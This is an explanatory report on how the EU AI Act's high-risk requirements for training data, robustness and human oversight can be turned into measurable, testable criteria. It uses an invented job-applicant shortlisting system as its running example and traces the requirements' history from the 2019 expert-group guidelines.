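# Specifying measurable requirements for training data, robustness and human oversight of high-risk AI

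## What EU law asks of high-risk AI and what a testable requirement is

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 and the final text appeared in July 2024, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. The Act sorts AI systems by the risks of their use. It bans nine practices, puts light duties or none on most systems, and keeps its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. High-risk systems must be built on well-governed data, be accurate and robust, and allow effective human oversight. These requirements go back to an expert group the Commission appointed in 2018.

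The Act states these duties in words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which cannot be tested until someone decides what to measure and what result is good enough. For most high-risk uses, the company that makes the system decides both.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended parts of the Act in July 2026, so some dates and a few definitions in the 2024 text are now out of date. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a convenient but unofficial consolidated version. It contains some copying errors, and where it differs from the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, the Official Journal prevails.

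### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 classes an AI system as high-risk based on either what people use it for or the product it belongs to.

Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples, including CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Whether a system is on the list depends on the purpose its provider intends. A language model that summarises meeting notes is not on the list, but a product that uses the same model to evaluate job candidates is.

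There is a way out. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment;
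- it only prepares the ground for an assessment.

A tool that converts uploaded CVs into one file format would plausibly qualify for the exemption. The provider has to write down why it considers the system exempt before sale and register it in an EU database. But a system in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

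An AI system is high-risk under the product route if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device in its own right also qualifies if its risk class requires outside assessment.

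The 2026 amendments narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A feature that only adds convenience or saves energy does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous.

The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. For products in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, the EU instead has to write corresponding requirements into each sector's own law. The EU's amending regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so a maker of AI-controlled machines will find its detailed duties in the machinery regulation once the Commission has added them.

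Borderline cases will be common. Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines with worked examples by 2 February 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May.

### The running example: a system that shortlists job applicants

Abstract duties are easier to judge when applied to a specific system. Suppose a software company sells employers a system that reads each application for a vacancy, scores it from 0 to 100 and proposes a shortlist. A typical vacancy draws 200 applicants, and the system proposes 20 of them. A recruiter at the employer reviews each proposal and can accept, change or reject it. The system, the companies and all the figures are invented.

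This system is clearly high-risk. Annex III names AI intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The software company cannot avoid this classification by arguing that its product only prepares the recruiter's decision, one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), because scoring applicants on their personal data is profiling. The recruiter's review does not change the classification either, but it is part of the human oversight that the Act requires.

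### Who has to do what

The software company is the **provider** because it develops the system and places it on the market under its own name. The provider has nearly all the design duties. It must make the system meet the requirements, run a quality management system, and carry out the conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing whether the system complies. It then signs a declaration of conformity and must keep the technical file available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

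The employer is the **deployer**, the body that uses the system under its own authority. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, in this case the recruiter. The employer must also monitor how the system performs, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

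An employer that puts its own brand on the system or substantially modifies it legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. An employer planning to retrain the scoring model on its own hiring records should first check whether that counts as a substantial modification.

A **notified body** is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. No notified body inspects the shortlisting system, because Article 43(2) prescribes "internal control" for every Annex III area except biometrics. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality system, technical file and development process. Notified bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products whose own safety law requires it.

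The first outsider to examine the shortlisting system may well be a **market surveillance authority**, the national regulator that polices products already on sale. Where its tasks require it, the authority gets full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. It can also obtain the source code, on a reasoned request, if it needs the code to assess conformity and if tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. From 2026, if the software company or another company in its group also built the general-purpose model the system runs on (a large language model, say), the Commission's AI Office supervises the company in place of the national authority.

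### The requirements in Articles 8 to 15

The requirements for the system itself take up eight articles.

| Article | Subject | Requirement in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Compliance | The system must meet the articles below, given its intended purpose and the state of the art. |
| 9 | Risk management | The provider must identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test the system. |
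| 10 | Data | Data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. |
| 11 | Technical documentation | The provider must prepare a file before sale that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date. |
| 12 | Record-keeping | The system must be able to log events automatically. |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Deployers must be able to interpret the output, with the help of clear instructions. |
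| 14 | Human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system effectively, and to override or stop it. |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | The system must reach an appropriate level of each and perform consistently throughout its life. |

Article 10 covers the data that trains the model, the validation data that developers use to tune it, and the testing data they hold back for an independent check. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, where customers will read them.

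### When the duties start to apply

Under the 2024 text, most of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the Official Journal, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The amending regulation is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Its preamble lists the late arrival of technical standards as one of the reasons.

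The dates now in force are:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of a use in Annex III, including the shortlisting system;
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because of a product law in Annex I.

At the end of 2026, Articles 8 to 15 do not yet bind anyone. Under the amended Article 111, a system on the market before its date of application comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's preamble, one unit lawfully on the market in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it can go on selling that version. That seems a fragile plan for a product that needs regular retraining. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

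### What makes a requirement testable

Article 9(8) is the closest the Act comes to defining a testable requirement. It requires testing "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric turns some aspect of performance into a number. A probabilistic threshold is most naturally read as a limit on how often something may go wrong. "Prior" matters as much as the other two terms, because a provider that picks its limit after seeing the results can always pass.

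A **testable criterion** has five parts: the property in question, a measure of that property, a test procedure, the conditions of the test, and the result that counts as a pass. If any part is missing, two competent testers can examine the same system and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

The requirement "the system shall be appropriately robust" is too vague to test. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when inputs, surroundings or components differ from those expected. CVs vary widely in layout, so a more specific criterion for the shortlisting system is that an applicant should not lose a place on the shortlist because their CV has two columns.

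| Part | "Appropriately robust" | A criterion with all five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Robustness, to nothing in particular | Stability of the shortlist when only the layout of a CV changes |
| Measure | None | Share of shortlisted applicants who lose their place |
| Procedure | None | Draw 2,000 shortlisted applications at random from the testing data, convert each to a two-column layout with the same words, and score it again while the rival applications stay as they were |
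| Conditions | None | The release version with its default settings, on vacancies of the kinds the provider sells it for |
| Pass | "Appropriately" | The upper 95% confidence limit for the share is no higher than 2% |

The last row needs some arithmetic. A sample of 2,000 gives only an estimate of the true share, so the criterion allows for bad luck in the draw. If p is the measured share and n the sample size, the upper limit (one-sided) is approximately

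p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If 26 of the 2,000 applicants lose their place, p is 1.3%, the upper limit is about 1.7%, and the system passes. If 34 lose their place, p is 1.7%, but the system fails because the upper limit is about 2.2%, above the 2% allowed. A tester given only the requirement "no more than 2%" might have passed it, because p itself is below 2%.

The Act does not set the 2% figure, so the provider has to choose it and be ready to defend it. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical file, requires a description of why the performance metrics suit the system. A criterion can also be testable without being a good one. This one starts from people already on the shortlist, so it would miss an applicant whom the system left off because of an unusual layout, and that applicant has the stronger complaint. The provider would need a separate criterion for that case.

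Providers may not have to invent every criterion, because some may come from harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that a standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to give detail to a law. A system that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is legally assumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This assumption, called presumption of conformity, applies only to what the standard specifies. If a standard described how to test robustness but left the pass mark open, the software company would still have to set the mark and justify it. When there is no standard, providers of certain biometric systems must also have them assessed by a notified body. The shortlisting system stays under internal control whether or not a standard exists, so without one the software company both writes the criteria and decides whether its product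 has met them.

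## From expert recommendations to legal duties

The software company in the example has to choose its own pass marks, so it has good reason to ask what the legislators meant by "appropriate" and "sufficiently". Much of the wording comes from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose 52 members published voluntary ethical guidance for organisations in 2019. Over the next five years the EU made part of that guidance compulsory but rarely made it more precise.

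### Seven ethical requirements

The High-Level Expert Group on AI (2018) published draft guidelines in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. It published the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's summary page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements it should meet. Most of these have counterparts in the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

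| The group's requirement | Where it went in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, which also covers accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 for data governance; privacy stays with data protection law |
| Transparency | Articles 12 and 13, on logging and on information for deployers |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Mainly Article 10, through the rules on representative data and bias |
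| Societal and environmental well-being | No requirement for high-risk systems |
| Accountability | Mainly Article 11, technical documentation |

The expert group put accuracy under technical robustness, along with security, fall-back plans and reproducibility (getting the same result when someone repeats a run under the same conditions).

Article 10 combines two of the group's requirements, data governance and non-discrimination. The European Commission did this on purpose. According to a footnote in its *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study that accompanied its proposal for the Act, the requirements for data and data governance put non-discrimination into practice. This narrows the group's idea somewhat. A system whose data represent the applicants perfectly can still treat older ones unfairly because of what its designers told it to optimise. The provider then has to catch the problem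 mainly through its risk management under Article 9.

### How seven became five

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document that sketched a future AI law. It listed five general requirements for high-risk systems: training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. A sixth item covered special rules for uses such as remote biometric identification. The Commission wrote that it had taken the group's guidelines into account. More than 350 organisations had tested the list of questions attached to the guidelines, and their feedback showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

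The Commission already wanted to treat AI used in hiring as high-risk in every sector, because hiring decisions can significantly affect individuals and because EU law protects equality in employment.

The proposal of April 2021 kept the five requirements. According to the European Commission's impact assessment, they "derived from" the group's guidelines after two years of preparatory work. In the White Paper consultation, 62% of respondents rated the quality of training data as very important, 62% said the same of robustness and accuracy, and 63% of human oversight. It is easier to agree that these things matter when nobody has yet specified how much of each a system must have.

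The Commission left out other principles from the group and the European Parliament because it considered them too vague, too hard to put into practice, or already part of other legislation. It left out privacy because other legislation already included it. It considered environmental and social well-being too vague and too hard to put into practice, along with the social responsibility and gender equality that the Parliament had asked for.

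Vagueness is an understandable reason for leaving out social well-being, but a weaker one for leaving out the environment. The group's assessment list, published nine months earlier, suggests measuring a system's energy use and carbon emissions. Both are easier to quantify than effective human oversight, which the Commission kept. Cost or political priority may have mattered more than vagueness, though the impact assessment gives neither as the reason.

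The seven principles appear in *Recital 27* of the final Act. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble that help readers interpret the articles. The Parliament's position of June 2023 included an article asking everyone who makes or uses AI to make their best efforts to follow a set of general principles, but the adopted Act has no such article. Recital 27 calls the seven principles "non-binding" and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct and, where possible, for the design of AI models. The software company cannot fail a conformity assessment for neglecting societal well-being, but a regulator could still turn to the recital when deciding what "appropriate" means.

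### How the wording changed

The next table sets the key phrases side by side. The first row uses the Commission's summary of the guidelines.

| Text | Data | Accuracy and robustness | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Guidelines, April 2019 | "quality and integrity of the data" | "accurate, reliable and reproducible" | "proper oversight mechanisms" |
| White Paper, February 2020 | "sufficiently representative" | "robust and accurate, or at least correctly reflect their level of accuracy" | "appropriate involvement by human beings" |
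| Proposal, April 2021 | "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" | "effectively overseen by natural persons" |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | The same list, with "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" added | Unchanged in substance | Unchanged in substance |

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy as well as a declaration of it. It does not keep the White Paper's alternative, under which a system need only "correctly reflect" its accuracy. If the shortlisting system overlooked 40% of the suitable applicants and the software company disclosed this in the instructions, the system would arguably have met the White Paper's alternative, but it would not comply with Article 15.

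Article 15 also omits the White Paper's requirement that outcomes be reproducible. A company writing test criteria should probably add it voluntarily, because a tester who gets a different shortlist on every run will struggle to verify anything else.

Eva Maydell drafted the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), which identified the lack of metrics for accuracy and robustness at European level as a current problem. Maydell proposed a common European benchmarking authority to bring together the national bodies that specialise in measurement, arguing that standards organisations set the standard but somebody else has to establish how to meet and measure it. The final Article 15 contains a much weaker version, which requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with such bodies,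 but creates no authority.

Article 14 changed less than the others, but its standard for overseers' understanding became less demanding. The proposal required measures that would let overseers "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, while the adopted text requires only that they be able to "properly understand" the "relevant" ones. A recruiter could not have met the proposed standard for a model whose developers cannot fully explain its scores. The adopted standard is achievable, but to test it, someone has to decide which limitations are relevant and what a recruiter must know about them.

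### The case of "free of errors"

The most instructive change is to Article 10(3), which in the Commission's proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

Taken literally, that is a perfectly testable requirement. It has a pass mark, which is zero, and a single wrong record is enough to fail the data set. The trouble is that almost nothing would pass. Suppose the software company trains its model on 100,000 past applications, and that only one record in 10,000 contains a mistake, such as a mistyped employment date. If the mistakes occur independently, the expected number is 10, and the chance of having none at all is

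(1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 22,000. Real application records are surely messier than that. The proposal's own preamble was milder than its article, since it spoke of data "sufficiently" free of errors in view of the system's purpose. A provider reading the two together could not be sure which one a regulator would enforce.

Objections came from both institutions that had to agree to the law. In the European Parliament's industry committee, Maydell's draft opinion called for "high but realistic standards" on data as well as accuracy, and a pragmatic way of reaching them. The Council, where the national governments sit, inserted the words "to the best extent possible" in its December 2022 position. It explained that it had adjusted many of the high-risk requirements, including those on data quality, to make them technically feasible and less burdensome.

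The Parliament as a whole adopted different wording in June 2023. The law firm Baker Botts, in its advice to companies, quotes the Parliament's version as "relevant, sufficiently representative, [and] appropriately vetted for errors". The final text of the EU AI Act's *Article 10* combines the Parliament's "sufficiently representative" with the Council's "to the best extent possible", and ties both completeness and freedom from errors to the system's intended purpose. The White Paper had already used "sufficiently" three years before the Parliament's version.

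The Parliament's phrase on errors might have been the most useful of the three for someone testing compliance. Vetting produces documentation, so an assessor can check whether it took place, who did it and how many records they examined. Neither the Parliament's phrase nor the adopted one settles how many errors may remain, but the adopted phrase makes the answer depend on what was possible, which the provider knows far better than any outsider.

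The reference to the intended purpose does help. In a system that ranks applicants on experience, an outdated postcode probably does little harm, but a wrong employment date could keep someone off the shortlist. The company can therefore defend a stricter limit for dates than for postcodes. A recital of the EU AI Act extends the same standard to labels, the "right answers" a model learns from. In the shortlisting system, a label might record whether an employer invited the applicant to interview.

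The European Commission's *Article 10* page carries the law as amended in July 2026, but the summary above the text still uses the old wording, describing the data as "free of errors" without the qualification. A company that wrote its criteria from the summary would set its error limit at zero.

### Why a checklist answer is not a criterion

The group did try to make its principles practical. In July 2020, after the trial with companies, it completed the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a set of more than a hundred questions that an organisation answers about its own system. These are typical:

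- on data and bias: "Did you test for specific target groups or problematic use cases?"
- on robustness: "Did you red-team/pentest the system?", meaning whether someone has deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses;
- on oversight: whether the people responsible have had "specific training on how to exercise oversight".

The list's nearest equivalent to Article 10 is under accuracy, where the group asks about measures to ensure that data are up to date, complete and representative of the environment in which the system will work. The questions on non-discrimination also cover representativeness. Those under "Data Governance" are mostly about data protection.

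Suppose the software company compared applicants over 55 with younger ones, found that the system shortlists the older group half as often, and released the product unchanged. Its truthful answer to the first sample question would still be "yes", because the question concerns what the team did, not how the system performed. A company that tested 30 applications would give the same answer as one that tested 30,000.

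In terms of the five-part definition, such a question usually specifies a property and sometimes suggests a procedure, but it omits the test conditions and the result that counts as a pass. The question on the list closest to a criterion is whether the team has metrics to test its chosen definition of fairness, but the team still picks the definition, the metric and the acceptable value.

The group intended all of this. The list is for self-assessment, its stated aim is to encourage reflection, and a disclaimer says its authors do not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. The software company can still make good use of the list as an index of topics for which it needs criteria.

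Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022) guided AI teams through ethics assessments of facial recognition, social media and other tools. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, they found that general questions about data often failed to help teams identify specific problems. The recommendations that the list generates from a team's answers were no more concrete. For example, "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system" gives an engineer almost no guidance on what to build.

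They also warned of "ethics bluewashing", which means looking ethical through superficial measures or unsupported claims, and thought the list's vague questions contributed to that risk. They proposed keeping the list as the core of an assessment and adding an analysis of who is affected, a map of where data flow, and a table of risks. In their table for a facial recognition system, the risk that operators rely too much on the machine scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 3 out of 5 for impact. The countermeasures are training courses and guidance on the system's accuracy.

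That is more specific than the original question. But the source is a position paper based on the practitioners' own cases, and it does not compare teams that used the additions with teams that did not. The scores are also judgements, and an assessor cannot tell from a 4 for over-reliance how many of the system's mistakes a trained operator should catch.

### Did industry water the guidelines down?

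The harshest criticism of the expert group came from one of its own members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In April 2019 he accused it of "ethics washing" in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, meaning that industry cultivates ethical debate to distract the public and delay binding law. He counted only four ethicists among the 52 members and thought industry far too strong. Metzinger had also worked on a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the social scoring of citizens. By his account, other members pressed for the term to be dropped, and the published guidelines use only the term "critical concerns". He nevertheless considered the guidelines the best of their kind in the world.

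The group's defenders reply that nobody offered the guidelines as a substitute for law. They point out that the guidelines list lawfulness as the first component of trustworthy AI, and that the group called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals in its June 2019 policy recommendations.

Later events mostly support the defenders on this point. A legislative proposal followed within about two years of the guidelines. It took up one of the red lines, general-purpose social scoring of citizens, which the European Commission's impact assessment includes among the practices to prohibit. It did not take up autonomous weapons, because the Commission treated purely military AI as outside the scope of the initiative. It is harder to say how much credit the group deserves, because the Commission's White Paper also linked the plans for regulation to the political programme of the Commission's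 president, Ursula von der Leyen.

Metzinger's other complaint, that the guidelines were deliberately vague, holds up better. Vague wording was tolerable in voluntary guidance, where each organisation could decide what it meant, but similar wording now appears in a law with penalties.

### What came from product safety law

The expert group accounts for only half of the Act's origins. The impact assessment's phrase "derived from" applies only to the five requirements, and the group was one of several influences on those. The Commission noted that the five were also largely consistent with principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and from the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU. It might well have arrived at a similar list without the group. Andrea Renda, a member of the group, also led the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory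 Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which estimated for the Commission what each of the five requirements would cost companies.

The legal mechanisms around the requirements have a different origin, because the European Commission modelled the Act on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's template for laws on products such as toys and lifts. The Act takes from this framework conformity assessment, harmonised standards that give a presumption of conformity, and market surveillance. It also relies on existing product safety law to define the product route into the high-risk category.

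The assessment list, by contrast, got almost no legal role. The impact assessment mentions it in a footnote as a possible basis for self-assessment under a voluntary quality label, an option the Commission did not choose. Gavornik and colleagues read that part of the document as recognising the list as a minimum requirement for conformity assessment, which goes further than the footnote. A completed list may be useful background in the software company's technical file, but it gives the company no presumption of conformity.

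Product safety law also gave the legislators a reason to leave the duties general. Under its template, a law contains "only high-level requirements setting the objectives and the expected outcomes", according to the impact assessment. Standards then supply the technical solutions, and committees can revise those standards as technology changes.

Toy safety is a good example of how a legal requirement can be made measurable. Under EU law, toys for children under three must not have small parts that a child could choke on. The harmonised standard tests for this with a small metal cylinder of fixed dimensions. A toy fails if a part fits entirely inside, so two laboratories using the same cylinder will nearly always agree.

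In the White Paper, the European Commission said it would specify the AI requirements further, to give everyone who had to comply "a clear benchmark". It relied largely on harmonised standards to provide that benchmark, and delays in producing them contributed to the Act's postponement.

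## Breaking a legal sentence into statements that can be checked

Until harmonised standards arrive, the software company has to turn the Act's sentences into criteria by itself. This difficulty is common in regulated software. A survey by Kosenkov and colleagues, cited in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), found 255 studies that report some challenge with compliance, 96 of which name the abstractness of regulations. Kosenkov and colleagues define compliance as a state in which a product's properties verifiably conform to criteria in the regulations. But Articles 8 to 15 mostly use adjectives instead of criteria, so someone has to break their sentences into checkable statements before measuring anything.

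### Five steps from a duty to a criterion

1. Isolate each "shall". It marks a duty, whereas "may" marks a permission. In a list, every item inherits the "shall" from the words that introduce it.
2. Name the object and the qualifier. The object is the thing the duty applies to, such as a data set. The qualifier is the word or phrase that sets how much is enough, such as "sufficiently". If one "shall" governs several qualities, give each its own line.
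3. State the harm the duty guards against: who suffers, and how, if the provider neglects it.
4. Decide whether the duty concerns a process, a property or a result in use.
5. Write the criterion, with its measure, procedure and conditions, and list the evidence an assessor would need to see.

Most mistakes happen at the fourth step. A process criterion concerns what people did, such as whether two people labelled each application independently. A property criterion concerns the system or its data before release, such as the share of employment dates that are wrong. A result criterion concerns what happens once customers use the system, such as how often recruiters restore an applicant the system left off the shortlist.

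Process criteria are easy to check because the evidence is paperwork, but a team can follow every procedure and still end up with bad data. Result criteria measure harm most directly, but the results are available late and depend partly on the employer, whom the provider does not control. A provider that has only one kind of criterion for an important duty should ask which problems could be found with the other two.

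### Article 10(3) for the shortlisting system

Article 10(3) has three sentences, two with "shall" and one with "may". The first requires that, for the intended purpose, training, validation and testing data sets be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. This produces twelve statements, one for each of the four qualities in each of the three data sets. The second requires "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, which adds three more statements.

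Everything here depends on the intended purpose, so the company has to define that first. Under Article 3(12), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the intended purpose covers the use and conditions that the provider specifies in the instructions and the technical file, and also in promotional and sales materials. If the instructions limit the system to office jobs in three countries, but the company promises shortlists "for any vacancy" in its brochure, it has arguably committed itself to data that represent warehouse workers and nurses, and rewriting the brochure may be the cheapest way to meet Article 10(3).

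The sentence with "may" allows the data sets to have these characteristics individually or in combination. If the training data contain 6,000 applicants over 55 and the testing data only 12, the combined data could represent this group well enough, but 12 people are far too few to show how the system treats older applicants. The company should write separate criteria for the testing data even where the law doesn't require them.

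The remaining steps give the following, with the pass marks still blank.

| Quality | Harm to an applicant | Measure and procedure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The score depends on facts with no bearing on the job | Share of input fields for which a reviewer outside the development team accepts a written link to the work | List of fields, reviewers' decisions |
| Sufficiently representative | The model misjudges people of a kind it has rarely met | Gap between each group's share of the data and its share of applicants for the vacancies the product serves | Both sets of counts, and the origin of the comparison figures |
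| Free of errors | A wrong date hides ten years of experience | Share of wrong values in each field, in a random sample checked against the original applications | The sample and the checkers' findings |
| Complete | The model treats a gap in the record as a gap in the career | Share of records with each field missing, and a list of vacancy types with no records at all | Counts by field and by vacancy type |
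| Appropriate statistical properties | The model learns that employers seldom invite older people | Share of applications labelled "invited to interview", by group | Table by group, with an explanation of each large difference |

All five rows describe properties of data. "To the best extent possible" needs a process criterion, because an error rate shows how many mistakes remain but not whether the company could have removed more. One example is a stopping rule, under which the team keeps checking and correcting until another round finds fewer errors than a number it fixed beforehand. The evidence is a log of the rounds and a note of which methods the team rejected and why.

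Article 10(3) contains no result criterion. Adding one is still sensible, because data can look fine in every row and still produce a system whose output recruiters constantly have to correct for one group of applicants.

### Two attempts at the whole chapter

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke down all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 in this way, starting from an international standard for writing engineering requirements. They split the articles into their smallest numbered units, then split any unit that contained a second "shall", "must" or "may". This gave 111 candidates. They dropped 24 that were permissions, addressed someone other than providers and deployers, or imposed no duty of their own, which left 87. Four raters sorted these into three classes: requirements that directly address a risk specific to AI, requirements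 to run a process, and requirements to produce a document.

| Article | Requirements | AI risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
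| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

So fewer than a third of the requirements directly concern what can go wrong with an AI system, and almost all of those are in Articles 10, 14 and 15, where a provider most needs measurements. But the classes do not exactly match process, property and result. Schnitzer and colleagues count most of Article 12 as process, yet a tester can check directly whether a system writes logs.

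The raters also wrote down the source of risk behind each requirement, and two researchers merged their 107 labels into a list of 40. Six come from Article 10(3): irrelevant data, erroneous data, incomplete data, poor preparation, inappropriate statistical properties and harmful bias. The list traces "insufficiently representative data" to Article 10(2)(d), which covers assumptions about data, although the words "sufficiently representative" are in 10(3). The list follows the 2024 text. Three of the 40 entries come from rules on sensitive data that the 2026 amendments have since moved into a new Article 4a.

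Anyone who applies the same rules for splitting the text should get the same 87 requirements, but sorting them into classes is less reliable. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored 0.61 for the AI-risk class, the lowest of the three, and one pair scored 0.46. All four raters were AI specialists at the same institution, so a lawyer might well have sorted the requirements differently. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and they call the list a minimum because Article 9 also obliges providers to look for other foreseeable risks. For "erroneous data", the software company still has to judge who could be harmed and how much error is too much, because the list doesn't specify either.

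*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's duties under 11 headings: the expert group's seven requirements, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It splits these into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 checks for gathering evidence, drawn mostly from international standards, an auditors' manual and data protection law. Each check is either a control, which examines procedures and safeguards, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. Each targets the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

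Only 13 of the 66 are tests, and some of those are tests in name only. One asks an assessor to "evaluate whether datasets are examined for representation gaps", which any team that looked for gaps will pass, whatever it found. The expert group's assessment list has the same weakness. The checks also cover little of Article 10(3). Buscemi and colleagues list nine checks under data governance, on matters such as encryption, consent and access rights, but none counts wrong or missing records. Representativeness comes under fairness, where one check is that sampling ensures "balanced representation". A balanced data set may not be representative. If 15% of applicants are over 55, a data set in which they make up half is balanced between older and younger people but does not match the applicant pool.

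Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The case shows that the scheme can organise a real project. For robustness, for example, the record includes tests with simulated attacks and under heavy network traffic. But it also mixes completed work with instructions for future work, and it does not specify the detection rate needed to pass. They describe the mapping as non-prescriptive and expect sectors to divide the duties differently.

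### Why the criteria are hard to write

Neither study supplies pass marks, and there are respectable reasons for that. Some of those reasons are stronger than others.

A measure can miss the quality it stands for. The shortlisting system's label, an invitation to interview, is only a stand-in for suitability. The company's team could check every label against the employers' records, find no mistakes, and still have data full of the employers' prejudices. Limiting the error rate will not fix that. Article 10(2)(d) requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". The company can then test its assumption by having experienced recruiters rate a sample of applications without seeing the outcomes, and comparing their ratings with the labels. Frequent disagreement would show that the label is a poor stand-in, but agreement would not rule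 out prejudice, because the recruiters may share it.

The right limit also depends on the use. A wrong entry under professional licences matters more for a nursing vacancy than for a copywriting one. This is a good argument against a single limit for every high-risk system in Europe, but a provider can still set limits for its own product, whose purpose it has to define anyway. A regulator can also set a separate limit for each use. The small-parts cylinder, for example, works partly because it applies only to toys for children under three.

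The objection about who bears the errors is harder to dismiss. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 100,000 training records contain a serious mistake, and all 2,000 belong to the 4,000 applicants with foreign diplomas, which the software reads badly. The overall error rate is 2%, but half of that group's records are wrong. A limit on the overall rate could let the company pass even though one group had all the serious mistakes. Separate limits for each group would expose the problem, though somebody would still have to decide how much extra cleaning to do on the records with foreign diplomas.

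A company that leaves the limit unwritten still makes that decision on the day it stops cleaning the data, and the applicants never hear of it. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the high-risk requirements aim to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Article 9(5) therefore requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges it. In practice, the provider of the shortlisting system judges first. Writing the limit down does not give a team of engineers any special authority to decide what applicants should put up with, but it does give a regulator or a works council something definite to object to.

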